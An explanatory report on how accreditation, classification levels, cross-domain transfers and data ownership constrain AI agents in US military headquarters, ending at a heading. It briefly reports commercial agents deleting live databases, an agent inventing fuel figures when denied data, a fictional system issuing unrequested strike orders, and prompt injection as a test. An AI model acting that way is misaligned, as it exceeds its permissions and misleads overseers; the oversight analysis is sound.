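# Network accreditation, classification and data silos as limits on military AI agents

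## What stands between an AI agent and a headquarters' data?

Armed forces have begun to bring AI agents into the headquarters that plan and run military operations. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks in several steps and can use tools, for example to search a database or change a record. Before an agent can work with a headquarters' data, an official has to accept the security risk of running the software, the software has to be able to run on the network that holds the data, and the data's owner has to grant it access. Governments created these requirements to protect secrets and networks, without language models in mind, but they now determine how much of a headquarters' work an agent can reach.

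The public record is fullest for the United States. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025.

### The work of a headquarters

An operational headquarters turns a mission from political and military leaders into tasks for the units that carry it out. A common American form is the joint task force, which puts forces from at least two military departments under one commander, usually for a limited purpose and time. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual *Joint Task Force Headquarters* (2018), numbered directorates divide the staff work. The J-2 supplies intelligence and analysis, the J-3 helps the commander direct operations, and the J-5 prepares plans, orders and estimates of the situation. The J-4 handles supply, maintenance and transport, and advises the commander on what logistic support is available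 for a proposed way of carrying out the mission, called a course of action. Once the commander has chosen a course of action, an operations order sets out who does what.

Much of this work is reading, comparing and rewriting. Officers condense reports into intelligence summaries and keep "running estimates". Army doctrine, as quoted in a Small Wars Journal article, defines a running estimate as a continuous assessment of whether the current operation is going as the commander intends and whether future operations are supportable. Whether an operation is supportable depends largely on fuel, ammunition and transport. According to the same article, staffs often give commanders raw data without analysis, so commanders leave meetings without what they need to decide.

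Language models look useful for military staff work. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (American University, 2025) reports that even basic models sped up staff estimates in its author's experiments at Marine Corps University. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, divides staff work into requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation. He expects software to beat people consistently at assignment, the routing of a task to the right office. He considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate, because a staff that copies a model's text cannot explain how it reached its conclusion. Canter is writing about offices in Washington, but a planning staff in the field goes through much the same stages.

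### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a prompt with text, which an officer copies elsewhere if it is useful. An agent can fetch the information it needs, work through intermediate steps and put the result where it belongs, if it has the tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, divides these into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Across 177,436 publicly available tools, Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27% of total use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, mostly of software-development tools, and excludes military networks, but it does show that civilian products, which the Pentagon buys and adapts, are moving towards action tools.

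Definitions of an AI agent differ on human supervision. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, reserves the term "autonomous AI agent" for systems that can act without human approval at each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a developer's choice, so a highly capable agent may still have to consult its user before every action. The second approach suits a headquarters better, because the question there is how much approval officers retain. Under this approach, a system that stops for permission at every step is still an agent.

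Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act, which depends on the tools available. An agent with only a calculator might run unattended for weeks, while one with a browser, a code editor and a mail account might ask for permission before every action.

On a military network, permissions govern what an AI agent's tools can reach. Read access lets the agent see data, and write access lets it create, change or send data. If an agent with only read access gets a fuel figure wrong, it can mislead the officer who reads its answer, but the error does no further harm until somebody acts on it. With write access, the agent can put the wrong figure straight into a system of record, the official database for a function such as personnel or supply, whose entries others act on. Stein cites cases in which agents in commercial use deleted live databases.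 Read access also risks the loss of secrets, which most military information rules exist to prevent.

### Following one request

An officer might instruct a planning agent that serves the J-5 of a joint task force to draft a course of action for moving a brigade, check that there is enough fuel and ammunition, and update the operations order to match. The agent would have to read the current order and the latest intelligence summary, write a plan, query the supply databases, compare stocks with expected consumption, and edit the order.

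The example is hypothetical, but the Pentagon is trying to build something close to it. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the Agent Network, announced in June 2026, is meant to connect agents with military users, analyse operational data and recommend courses of action under human supervision. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was to lead the project, but it has since been rebranded as the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on President Trump's orders (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Open research does not yet cover everything the Pentagon wants. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI designs that follow doctrine through the entire planning cycle as largely unexplored.

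#### Accreditation of the software

Before an officer can use an AI agent on a government network, the software needs an authority to operate (ATO), a signed decision that the system may run there and that the signatory accepts its remaining risk. The authorizing official signs or refuses, and answers for that risk. The decision is part of a seven-step procedure, the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which also provides for monitoring afterwards. Another organisation may accept the same security assessment instead of doing its own, a practice known as reciprocity, or it may insist on repeating the work.

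Approval of a commercial product can take a long time. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Until the J-5's agent has its own approval, the headquarters has no agent, and the officer drafts the plan by hand or with existing software.

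#### Classification of the network

The authorizing official's approval covers a particular system in a particular setting, and the US military keeps information of different sensitivity on separate networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, SIPRNet goes up to SECRET, and JWICS handles TOP SECRET intelligence. A program on NIPRNet cannot directly open a file on SIPRNet. Data moves between the networks through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that inspects what passes.

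The data for the planning request may be spread across three networks, with some of the supply figures on NIPRNet, the operations order on SIPRNet, and part of the intelligence behind the order on JWICS. ChatGPT Mil, the version the Pentagon approved in August, is accredited for controlled unclassified information. Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* suggests that logisticians could use it to reconcile supply updates. It could therefore help with an unclassified fuel table, but it could not be given a SECRET order.

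According to Reuters, as retold in bzh.life's *Пентагон веде переговори із розробниками ШІ для використання нейромереж у засекречених системах*, most of the AI tools that technology companies had adapted for the US military were available only on unclassified networks in February 2026. Staff used them mainly for administration, while planning and targeting took place on classified networks. By May, the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. These agreements did not in themselves provide working agents. In September, Canter still named system classification as the most important of the government's own constraints on automating staff work, and expected unclassified work to advance faster.

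#### Permission of the data owner

An approved agent on the right network may still lack access to the supply database. The database's owner, which may be a military service or a logistics agency outside the task force, decides who can query it. A database becomes a data silo when the owner's rules, an incompatible format or a missing connection keep other units and systems out. The owner can also grant partial access, such as letting the agent read stock levels but not change them.

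Beyond habit, owners have reason to be cautious because an AI system can combine protected data to reveal something more sensitive. Garrett Lee, an executive at the security vendor Broadcom, gave a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer amounts to an assessment of the force's weak points, which no single source contained. Lee's company sells protection against this kind of exposure, and he described no actual incident. Still, the fuel and ammunition check in the example is close to his question, and an owner who approves access to one table cannot easily foresee what an agent will infer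 by combining it with others.

None of these permissions can replace another. The authorizing official cannot release the supply agency's data, and the agency cannot move the agent to SIPRNet. Without an ATO, the officer has no agent and knows it. A refusal of access to the supply database is harder to spot, because the agent may still produce a fluent course of action based on assumed fuel stocks. The officer then has to notice that the agent never checked the actual stocks.

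### Autonomy creep

Autonomy creep is the gradual transfer of staff decisions to machines without anyone explicitly deciding to transfer them. A commander who signs a directive allowing an agent to order fuel up to a set limit has delegated authority openly, so that is not creep. In the planning example, creep would mean the agent moving up the following ladder without anyone ever deciding how far it should go.

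| Rung | What the agent does | Access it needs | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Condenses the current order, intelligence and supply reports | Read | Devises the plan |
| Draft | Writes a course of action and new wording for the order in a separate file | Read, plus a workspace of its own | Checks, edits and copies the text |
| Recommend | Compares several courses of action against fuel and ammunition and ranks them | Read, usually from more sources | Chooses |
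| Enter into the system | Changes the official operations order | Write | Reviews the change before release |
| Send | Issues the changed order to subordinate units | Write, with effect outside the headquarters | Monitors, and countermands if necessary |

The line between read and write access falls fairly high on this ladder. An agent can recommend options without changing an official record, and those recommendations may already shape the decision. If the officer always picks the top-ranked option, the agent is in practice making the choice, even though its permissions haven't changed.

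Creep can therefore happen in two ways. The agent may move to a higher level of autonomy, or it may stay at the same level while people check it less. The levels that Feng and colleagues propose help with the second because they describe the user's role, which shifts from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An officer who approves each change to the order can drift into only observing the changes, particularly under pressure. Canter warns that high stress can lead people to give in to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, includes one in which a system at the intermediate level performs most tasks and depends on a person only for critical decisions. The degree of human control then depends largely on who decides what is critical and whether that list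 gets shorter.

A fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine imagines this from a commander's point of view. Without being asked, a planning system called DELPHI fills her screen with draft strike orders and a new allocation of air defences while the people in the room wait for her to decide. The scene isn't evidence of what real systems do, but it illustrates how a system that has only drafted orders, and sent none, could still put pressure on a commander by giving her a finished plan to accept or resist.

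### Safeguard or delay

Accreditation, classification and data ownership can be seen either as a safeguard in this process, which changes what authority an agent ends up with, or as a delay, which changes only when the agent gets that authority.

Suppose that two years after its first request, the planning agent has every approval. If it now enters changes into the order and sends them out, as it would have done earlier without the barriers, then the barriers only delayed it. If it still only recommends changes, because the supply agency never granted write access or because the authorizing official made human release of every order a condition of the ATO, then the barriers were a safeguard.

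If the delay answer is right, agents on SIPRNet should reach the same levels of authority as those on NIPRNet, only later. The gap should shrink as officials speed up approvals, and approval itself should not limit an agent to a particular level. If the safeguard answer is right, differences should remain after approval. Write access should stay rarer than read access even where agents have been running for years, and limits should remain when a newer model replaces the old one. A jump in authority after someone lifts a barrier fits both answers, so it does little to distinguish them without comparable agents whose barriers stayed in place.

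Senior officials mostly describe the barriers as a source of delay. A Pentagon memo on using AI to manage classification attributes "dysfunction" to outdated procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department is also testing AI agents to automate parts of the ATO process, as Edwards (2026) noted in *Cameron Stanley*. Outside government, CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the whole staff system is too slow and should be replaced by smaller staffs built around AI. These complaints don't settle whether the barriers are useful, because a procedure that wastes a great deal of time can still limit an agent's authority.

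The answer may also differ by barrier and by type of access. Classification might only delay an agent's reading of the order, while the owner of a supply database might permanently prevent it from changing a record. A delay can also have lasting effects if a headquarters uses the time to write rules on what agents may send. Those rules then set the limit, and the barrier's contribution depends on whether anyone would have written them without the delay.

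## What does security accreditation check, and what does it leave out?

Of the three barriers, only accreditation examines the agent's own software. It assesses the risk that intruders, careless users or faulty code will expose data, corrupt it or make it unavailable. An ATO does not show that the agent plans well or determine how much staff work it should take over.

The legal basis for accreditation is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer responsible for protecting the agency's systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed the Risk Management Framework (RMF) so that agencies could comply with the act. The Pentagon's chief information officer delegates accreditation authority to the military services and the major operational commands, which appoint authorizing officials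 for particular missions or technologies.

Two studies describe how security accreditation works in practice. For *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025), graduate students at the Naval Postgraduate School interviewed 17 military and civilian staff from the Navy and Air Force in autumn 2024, and combined the interviews with regulations and earlier audits to map the process. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on government documents, congressional testimony and practitioners' accounts, and follows an imaginary drone swarm from purchase to use. Both studies are qualitative, so they are better evidence of where approvals get stuck than of how often.

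### The planning agent's route through the RMF

Suppose that a program manager, the official responsible for buying and fielding a system, wants to put the J-5's planning agent on SIPRNet.

#### Prepare

The program manager has to find an authorizing official with authority over the agent and time to review it. The system's owner and that official then draft a document describing the system's purpose and their first estimate of its risks.

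Finding the right authorizing official can take months. According to Carroll, there is no central directory of them. The Air Force and Space Force alone have had more than two dozen, each with their own forms and expectations. A planning agent that reads supply data could plausibly fall under the official for logistics or the one for enterprise IT. Carroll reports that at least one program found a backlog of more than a year. If the agent also handles the most sensitive intelligence on JWICS, it needs another authorization from an official in the intelligence agencies, over whom the Pentagon has no authority.

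#### Categorise

The owner and the official rate the harm a security failure would cause as low, moderate or high, and assign the impact level that fits the data. For example, an agent that handles SECRET orders belongs at Impact Level 6 (IL6).

Disagreements about which impact level applies are more common at the lower levels. IL4 and IL5 both cover sensitive unclassified data, but IL5 applies to a "national security system" and costs more to meet. Carroll found that officials interpret that phrase differently. The agent's contractor would also face the question of which level applies, because it needs an unclassified copy of the agent to build and test updates on, and that copy requires its own ATO.

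#### Select controls

A control is a security requirement, such as encrypting stored data or recording who opened a file. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000 controls, and several hundred apply to most military systems. The program proposes a list of controls, and the authorizing official accepts or changes it.

Officials often care about only some of these controls but rarely write down which ones, so companies have to guess. Other officials insist on every applicable control before they sign. In Carroll's imaginary case, the official does this because they worry the program will stop improving security once it has its ATO.

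#### Implement

The contractor puts the controls in place, describes them in a System Security Plan, and files the evidence in eMASS, the Pentagon's compliance database. Porchia and Finkenstadt's map shows 17 consecutive eMASS tasks before the final review. These tasks take from a few weeks to more than six months, depending largely on the quality of the paperwork.

Accreditation takes less work for software that runs on a platform with its own ATO. At US Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies around the world, applications inherit about 80% of their controls from the command's software platform, so only the rest have to be proven.

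#### Assess

Assessors check whether the controls work and record the results in a Security Assessment Report. Their methods range from a telephone conversation to a physical inspection. Carroll argues that few people understand current threats, the software and the mission well enough to judge all three together, and that AI makes the shortage worse. In her example, an assessor with no experience of AI systems has one or two weeks for the assessment, so the engineers spend much of that time translating their design into compliance language.

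#### Authorise

If the authorizing official finds the risks in the report acceptable, they issue the ATO as a memo that sets out when the system may start operating, on what conditions, and when the approval expires.

The officials who approve systems may be responsible for hundreds of them with only a handful of staff. Many lack detailed knowledge of the software they approve, and Carroll found that they tend to treat complete, familiar-looking paperwork as a sign of a well-run program. A secure system can therefore wait for months and then go back to its owner because a document is missing.

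#### Monitor

After approval, the program has to track changes to the agent, check that its controls still work and report problems. This continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll describes it as one of the least consistently executed parts of the RMF. The same staff also handle new approvals, so officials tend to set an expiry date and review the system again when that date arrives.

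### What the authorizing official can decide

The official who decides on accreditation has several options between full approval and refusal. The Navy can give a system interim authority to test on military networks for up to six months. Porchia and Finkenstadt found that programs typically receive conditional approval, with specific criteria for monitoring. The official can also ask for more documents or put off the decision, which is usually the safest choice for the official personally. The law emphasises preventing breaches, and officials bore little responsibility for delays until Congress recently began to require written reasons for them.

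The military can also refuse to accredit a system. In an August 2025 memo on financial reporting systems, *Denial of Authorization to Operate for Internal Controls Over Financial Reporting Systems*, the U.S. Army announced that it was taking systems that failed cyber inspections offline until their owners fixed them.

An Air Force ATO lasts up to three years, but a major change to the system or a new threat can bring the review forward. The Navy reaccredits its systems every 18 to 36 months. Some approvals are shorter because a program has guaranteed funding for only one year, and the approving official doubts that it could maintain the system's security after that.

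A continuous ATO removes most of these repeat reviews. The authorizing official approves the process developers use to build, test and release software, and each new version that passes the automated checks goes live without another signature. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, introduced this approach in 2018. The Pentagon's 2024 criteria require constant monitoring, active defence against attacks, and development practices that build in security from the start. A program still needs a first approval, and a continuous ATO does not make that easier to get.

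Reciprocity is supposed to help when a system moves between organisations. The planning agent might arrive at the joint task force with an Air Force ATO and need approval from an Army official. According to Carroll, reciprocity often fails because the second official wants different controls, may not know that a reusable assessment exists, and has little incentive to rely on someone else's judgment. Programs then start again and upload much of the same evidence.

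Some of this repetition has a purpose. An ATO covers people, procedures and technology together, for a particular mission. If the J-3 wants to use the J-5's planning agent to direct current operations, the software may be the same but the consequences of an error are different. A fresh review gives an official a chance to notice this, and automatic reciprocity between missions would remove that chance, though it would save time.

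### How long approval takes

In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Washington conference that accreditation can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a War on the Rocks commentary, gives a somewhat lower estimate and cites a survey of Pentagon decision-makers.

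| Source | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 | Interviews and process map |
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | As little as 5 weeks | The Air Force's fast-track procedure |
| Carroll | Up to 36 months | One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects |
| GovCIO Media | As long as 2 years | Stanley's statement |
| Kane and Chaudhry | 12 to 18 months | The commentary's estimate for a single ATO |
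| Kane and Chaudhry | No respondent reported less than 6 months | Survey of decision-makers, mid-2026 |

None of these is an official average. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found none, either for the whole process or for individual steps. People also start counting at different points: program managers when they award the contract, contractors when they learn the requirements, and authorizing officials when they receive a complete package.

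Separating first approvals from later ones makes the figures easier to understand. Most claims of very fast approval concern programs that already have an accredited platform, automated checks and a working relationship with an official. A company new to the Pentagon has none of these. Practitioners told Carroll that such companies spend a disproportionate share of their time on the early steps, before anyone assesses the software. In the firm's survey, more than half of the projects lost time because people could not get credentials or access to the right portal.

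The cost of accreditation is harder to establish than how long it takes. Compliance uses program money that would otherwise pay for features, while the official who demands it has no budget at stake. Carroll also cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and found that agencies declined to sponsor cloud services they wanted because they would have had to pay for extra staff.

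Much of this waiting only delays an agent. Any lasting limit would have to come from what the official examines or from the conditions in the memo.

### Security ratings and decision authority

The RMF rates systems by confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the planning agent, a loss of confidentiality would let an outsider read the operations order. A loss of integrity would mean an unauthorised change to the order or the fuel figures, and a loss of availability would leave the staff without the agent when they needed it. An agent that has permission to edit the order but edits it badly causes none of these security failures.

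One version of the agent might write a draft for an officer to check, while another changes the official order and sends it to subordinate units. Both use the same secret data, so their confidentiality rating should be the same. The second might receive a higher integrity rating, because tampering with it would do more damage, and it would then need stronger protection against tampering. But these ratings don't require anyone to ask whether an officer should approve an order before it goes out.

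The controls come closer to addressing that question. NIST's catalogue includes least privilege, the rule that an account should have only the access its task requires. An assessor who applies it can object if an agent that only drafts plans also has write access to the supply database. But the program defines the task, so if it describes the agent's job as updating supply records, write access is necessary and the agent meets the control.

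An authorizing official could require an officer to approve each order, since an ATO covers procedures and people as well as software. But the decision to add that condition would be up to the individual official, whose training and legal duties concern cybersecurity.

### What counts as a major change?

Suppose the contractor wants to replace the planning agent's language model six months into the agent's three-year ATO. The new model would use the same network, accounts and tools, so little may have changed for security. But the agent might interpret orders differently, make different mistakes in its fuel calculations, or take more steps before it asks an officer for help.

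The rules are unclear on whether replacing a model requires a new authorization. Programs must document significant changes and may have to resubmit the system, but Carroll points out that nobody has defined "significant" precisely. Porchia and Finkenstadt leave the recertification of evolving AI models to future research, along with the question of whether officials could certify part of a model's update without reviewing the entire system. Under a continuous ATO, the replacement might need no new signature at all. The tools that Porchia and Finkenstadt's interviewees mention scan code for vulnerabilities, and a model that reasons badly about logistics could pass such a scan.

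A new tool is more likely to attract the attention of security staff. If the contractor connects the agent to a mail server or another database, the connection creates a new route for data and attackers, which is the kind of change those staff know how to assess.

Granting write permission may attract the least attention, even though it can change the agent's authority the most. If the agent is already connected to the supply database, an administrator might give it write access by changing a setting, without touching the agent's code. The agent would then enter changes instead of only recommending them. Whether the authorizing official learns of the new access depends on the terms of the ATO and on which changes the program considers significant.

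Program managers have a reason to interpret the word narrowly. Carroll's imaginary program manager can release an update and ask forgiveness later, or hold it back for months while soldiers work without the fixes they need. Such a manager is unlikely to submit a permission change for review unless the ATO memo clearly requires it. The official could prevent this by naming the approved model, tools and write permissions in the memo, but would then need enough staff to review every change.

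### Who tests how the agent behaves?

Kane and Chaudhry distinguish accreditation, which checks whether software would put the network at risk, from what they call capability evaluation. Capability evaluation examines whether the system does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails.

An evaluation of the planning agent might start by comparing its fuel calculations on old planning problems with those of experienced officers. Testers could then withhold the supply data to see whether the agent reports the gap or makes up a figure. They could also plant misleading instructions in a document the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Kane and Chaudhry want testers to repeat such tests with every new model version. They also propose experiments on how carefully people check a system's output at the pace of real operations, which could help detect autonomy creep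 that involves no change in permissions.

In comparable Army evaluations in 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps found that the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The results are too old to show how well Maven works today, and its image recognition is a different technology from a language model that writes plans. But the evaluations show that the military can measure a system against the people whose work it takes over, which an ATO does not require.

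Kane and Chaudhry identify two Pentagon offices that could do this testing, and argue that neither has the capacity. The Responsible AI Office, part of the organisation that Stanley heads, began developing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, but then lost staff to a resignation programme and the return-to-office order. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which tests weapons and other systems under realistic conditions, lost about half its staff in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it seven days to make the cut. It has since removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

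New policy has not filled the gap. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made the reliability and controllability of AI one of its four pillars, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it did not name an office to check them or provide any money. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

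Kane and Chaudhry argue for more testing, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of AI. Their claim that the Pentagon has no adequate testing capacity anywhere is a judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. The staff losses are more concrete, and they make it unlikely that anyone routinely uses the months of waiting for an ATO to test how an agent behaves.

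Kane and Chaudhry want provisional security approval to replace the slow ATO as the default for models that change quickly, as long as a separate capability test remains in place. If they are right about the two offices, the ATO process barely examines the agent's judgment, so speeding it up would remove little of that scrutiny.

### The Army's battlefield platform

A dispute over the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform shows what a security review can achieve when an authorizing official objects. NGC2 combines radios, computers, shared data and applications, some of which use AI. It replaces separate systems for functions such as artillery, logistics and airspace. An AI agent in an Army headquarters could eventually run on a platform like this.

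On 18 July 2025, the U.S. Army gave the prototype contract for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) to a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The contract was worth $100 million, and the partners included Palantir and Microsoft, according to a Reuters story that BNN Bloomberg published as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

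#### The memo

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, was the authorizing official for the prototype. In a memo of 5 September 2025, Chiulli wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did.

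The platform also hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection, and that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk".

The memo became public about four weeks later through Breaking Defense, a trade publication. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli complaining about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

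These were conventional security faults, but they would have let an AI agent working through an ordinary user's account read everything on the platform, including data its user had no clearance to see. Without logs, investigators would have struggled to establish what the agent had read or changed.

#### The replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which did not address the criticism of the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce its cybersecurity risks.

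Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports a more specific explanation from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. He said the company had switched on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype had left out, which would explain a quick repair. Garciga said the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, although one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. These assurances come from the Army and its contractors, who had an interest in showing that the program was back on track.

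The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to officials putting their concerns in a memo. He said this was "not how we're going to do business" and that they should have raised the concerns in conversation. The next official can learn from a written finding what the problem was, and a program under pressure will find it harder to ignore, though a conversation may well be faster.

#### From prototype to wider use

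The Army kept testing. On 16 September, eleven days after the memo, soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado fired howitzers in the first of a series of NGC2 exercises, and a second followed in October.

On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, which supplies information to NGC2's applications, as the Army announced in *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The award fell under a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. Lockheed Martin, which had been developing a different data layer with the 25th Infantry Division, would help put Anduril's version into use there.

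About 10,000 soldiers took part in a larger exercise in the Mojave Desert in July. When it ended on 29 July, the Army declared the platform "ready to scale" and said the headquarters of I Corps, in Washington state, would receive it next (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). Soldiers gave DefenseScoop a more mixed account, describing overheated equipment, unreliable connections and applications that did not show all the data they needed (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026).

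In August GAO criticised the Army for lacking a detailed fielding schedule and an estimate of the platform's lifetime cost. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) also notes that the Army had rated the Anduril prototype low in technical risk. That rating and Chiulli's "very high risk" can both be correct, because a system may be easy to build but insecure.

#### What the review changed

The Army's security practice appears much stricter than it was in September 2025. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command and control, said every application now undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. The Army has also excluded companies that could not meet its security requirements. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported from the July exercise that, during recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour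 in one application and isolated the application while staff investigated. It is unclear how much of this is due to Chiulli's memo, since Army leaders say cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning.

Accreditation seems to have been more of a safeguard than a delay in the case of the original faults. If the Army's account is accurate, the platform gained lasting limits on what users could see, and testing continued almost without interruption. Those limits would also apply to an agent working through a user's account.

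Chiulli's published objections dealt with access, logging and vulnerable code, not with how much the platform's AI should decide. A planning application could address all of these objections and still be allowed to issue orders without an officer's approval.

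## What do classification levels stop an agent from reading and writing?

Classification limits an agent more directly than accreditation does, because it determines which data can share a network with the agent. The US government's three main classification levels, according to DW, are confidential, secret and top secret. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defines them by whether disclosure would do "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, respectively. Rules based on these levels tightly restrict what the planning agent can read but put far fewer limits on what it can change.

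### The impact levels

A cloud's impact level determines what Pentagon data it may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, sets the requirements. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone disclosed it, altered it or made it unavailable.

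| Level | Data it may hold | Confidentiality and integrity rating | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Data cleared for public release, and some other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Moderate | Public cloud allowed, with access over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports operations | Moderate | Strong virtual separation |
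| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High | Physical separation from customers outside the federal government |
| IL6 | Classified information up to SECRET | High | Dedicated infrastructure in a facility approved for classified work |

Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but a law or government policy requires or permits officials to restrict who sees it. DISA's cloud security levels skip 1 and 3 because DISA dropped them from an earlier scheme of six, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

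The J-5's planning agent could read an unclassified fuel table stored at IL4 or IL5, but the operations order needs IL6. An IL6 cloud has to process, store and manage its data in a closed environment, which users normally reach through SIPRNet, so an agent there cannot send an officer's question to a model on the internet. The supplier has to install the model inside the SECRET environment instead, on infrastructure that DISA expects to be an exact or close copy of the commercial version.

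An agent can run in a cloud service at a given impact level only after two approvals. First, DISA's authorizing official gives the service a provisional authorization, which confirms that it is secure enough for data at that level. The mission's authorizing official then decides whether to grant an authorization to operate (ATO) to the system that will run in the service.

### Is IL7 an impact level?

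In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies whose products would run in IL6 and IL7 environments. The announcement does not define IL7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

DISA's guide and its companion for organisations that use these clouds, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), both end at IL6 and leave missions above SECRET to other policies. The older scheme had only six levels, so IL7 does not come from there either. Edwards reported that Oracle, one of the eight companies, told customers its government cloud covers Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, and listed top secret and special access environments separately. A special access program restricts especially sensitive information to people approved for that program.

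IL7 therefore looks like a label for TOP SECRET environments, unless the Pentagon has defined it in a later or unpublished document. The requirements for an IL6 cloud are public, but there is no equivalent public list for IL7. So outsiders can learn little from a company's statement that its model is approved for IL7 about what the model may connect to.

### How data crosses between networks

Governments commonly run a separate network for each classification level, as the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, explains in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019). Specialists call the more sensitive of two networks the high side and the other the low side. If the two have no permanent connection, an air gap protects the high side, and people have to carry data across on discs or drives.

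DISA's software developers often burned CDs to move data from their unclassified environment to the SECRET one until recently, when they received approval to use a cross-domain solution, as Mohseni reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (2025).

A cross-domain solution can control transfers manually or automatically, according to the Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025). If the planning agent on SIPRNet needs a weather forecast from NIPRNet, an automatic transfer would work roughly as follows:

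1. The device accepts the forecast from a source whose identity it has verified.
2. It compares the file with a set of rules and blocks anything the rules do not expressly allow.
3. It cleans or converts the contents to remove malicious code.
4. It delivers the result to an approved destination on SIPRNet, without opening a direct connection between the networks.
5. It records what it passed or blocked.

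Many of these devices include a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. If part of the device fails, the channel should close.

Another type, an access solution, lets a person view several networks from one workstation without moving data between them. An officer can read a SECRET order next to an unclassified forecast and combine the two mentally. The agent runs on one network, so it still needs data from the others transferred to it.

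#### Who approves a transfer

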